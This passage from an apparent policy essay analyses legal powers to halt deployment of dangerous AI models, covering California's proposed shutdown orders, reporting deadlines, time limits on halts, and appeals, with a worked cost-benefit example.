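The insurer must cover all the deposits if the bank fails later, so the size of the loan doesn't affect its decision. The central bank can lose only what it lends, so it becomes more reluctant as the loan grows. It makes the right choice about the small loan but would refuse the large one far too often. (With a very small loan, it would have so little to lose that it would lend too readily.)

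A company's safety committee might judge a two-week delay well but hesitate over a shutdown that would cost the company a year's revenue. State officials wouldn't lose that revenue. California's plan divides the work roughly this way. Developers would have to contain a problem first, and the state would step in only if the danger were grave and the company couldn't or wouldn't act.

A developer that loses control only when a problem is large can keep control for as long as it can describe the problem as small. Faster reporting would help. California's report recommends cutting the reporting deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and Al Bayan reports a deadline of 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.

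### Time limits and the return of control

Officials who would take the blame for a disaster have little reason to lift a halt, even after the danger has passed. A time limit forces them to decide again. For example, an order might lapse after 14 days unless they produce new evidence or explain why the old evidence still applies.

A developer could respond by stalling. If tests take 20 days and the halt order lasts 14, a dangerous model might return to use before anyone knows the result. The law could pause the time limit whenever the developer withheld access or failed to answer a question. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a halt on such a release should continue until someone explicitly decides to end it.

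Conditions for returning control also limit what the recipient can demand. If an order states the danger that caused it and the test for whether that danger has passed, officials can't easily hold out for unrelated concessions. Under California's report, the state would rescind a shutdown order once the imminent danger had passed, and its emergency office would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance. But the official who ordered the shutdown might be slow to admit that the danger was over, so an independent tester would be a better judge.

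### Appeals

An appeal protects a developer from a biased or mistaken official. Under California's plan, an order would take effect at once and stay in force during a court challenge, although the developer could ask the court to suspend it temporarily. Enforcing the order before the court rules makes sense if a few days' delay would do far less damage than the harm the order might prevent.

A court that reverses many bad halts can still do more harm than good if it also releases a few dangerous models. In the earlier example, 2% of 100,000 models are dangerous, and the test leads the recipient to stop 9,800 acceptable models and 1,800 dangerous ones. If every developer appeals, the court might release half of the acceptable models and 5% of the dangerous ones. At a gain of 1 for each acceptable model and a loss of 100 for each dangerous one, the public gains 4,900 from the acceptable models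 but loses 9,000 from the 90 dangerous ones. If the court still releases half of the acceptable models, appeals do more good than harm only when it releases fewer than about 2.7% of the dangerous ones.

Few judges could answer an unfamiliar technical question that accurately. They are better able to check whether officials had the legal power they used, considered the tester's report and chose a measure that fitted the danger. A specialist panel could review the estimate of risk, though it would need its own staff and access to the model.

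Appeals could also make officials too permissive, much as firms' complaints did in Leaver's theory, because only developers would bring them. The law could make the pressure more even by letting an evaluator appeal when officials refuse to act on a serious warning, but this would also give one more party a chance to delay a release.
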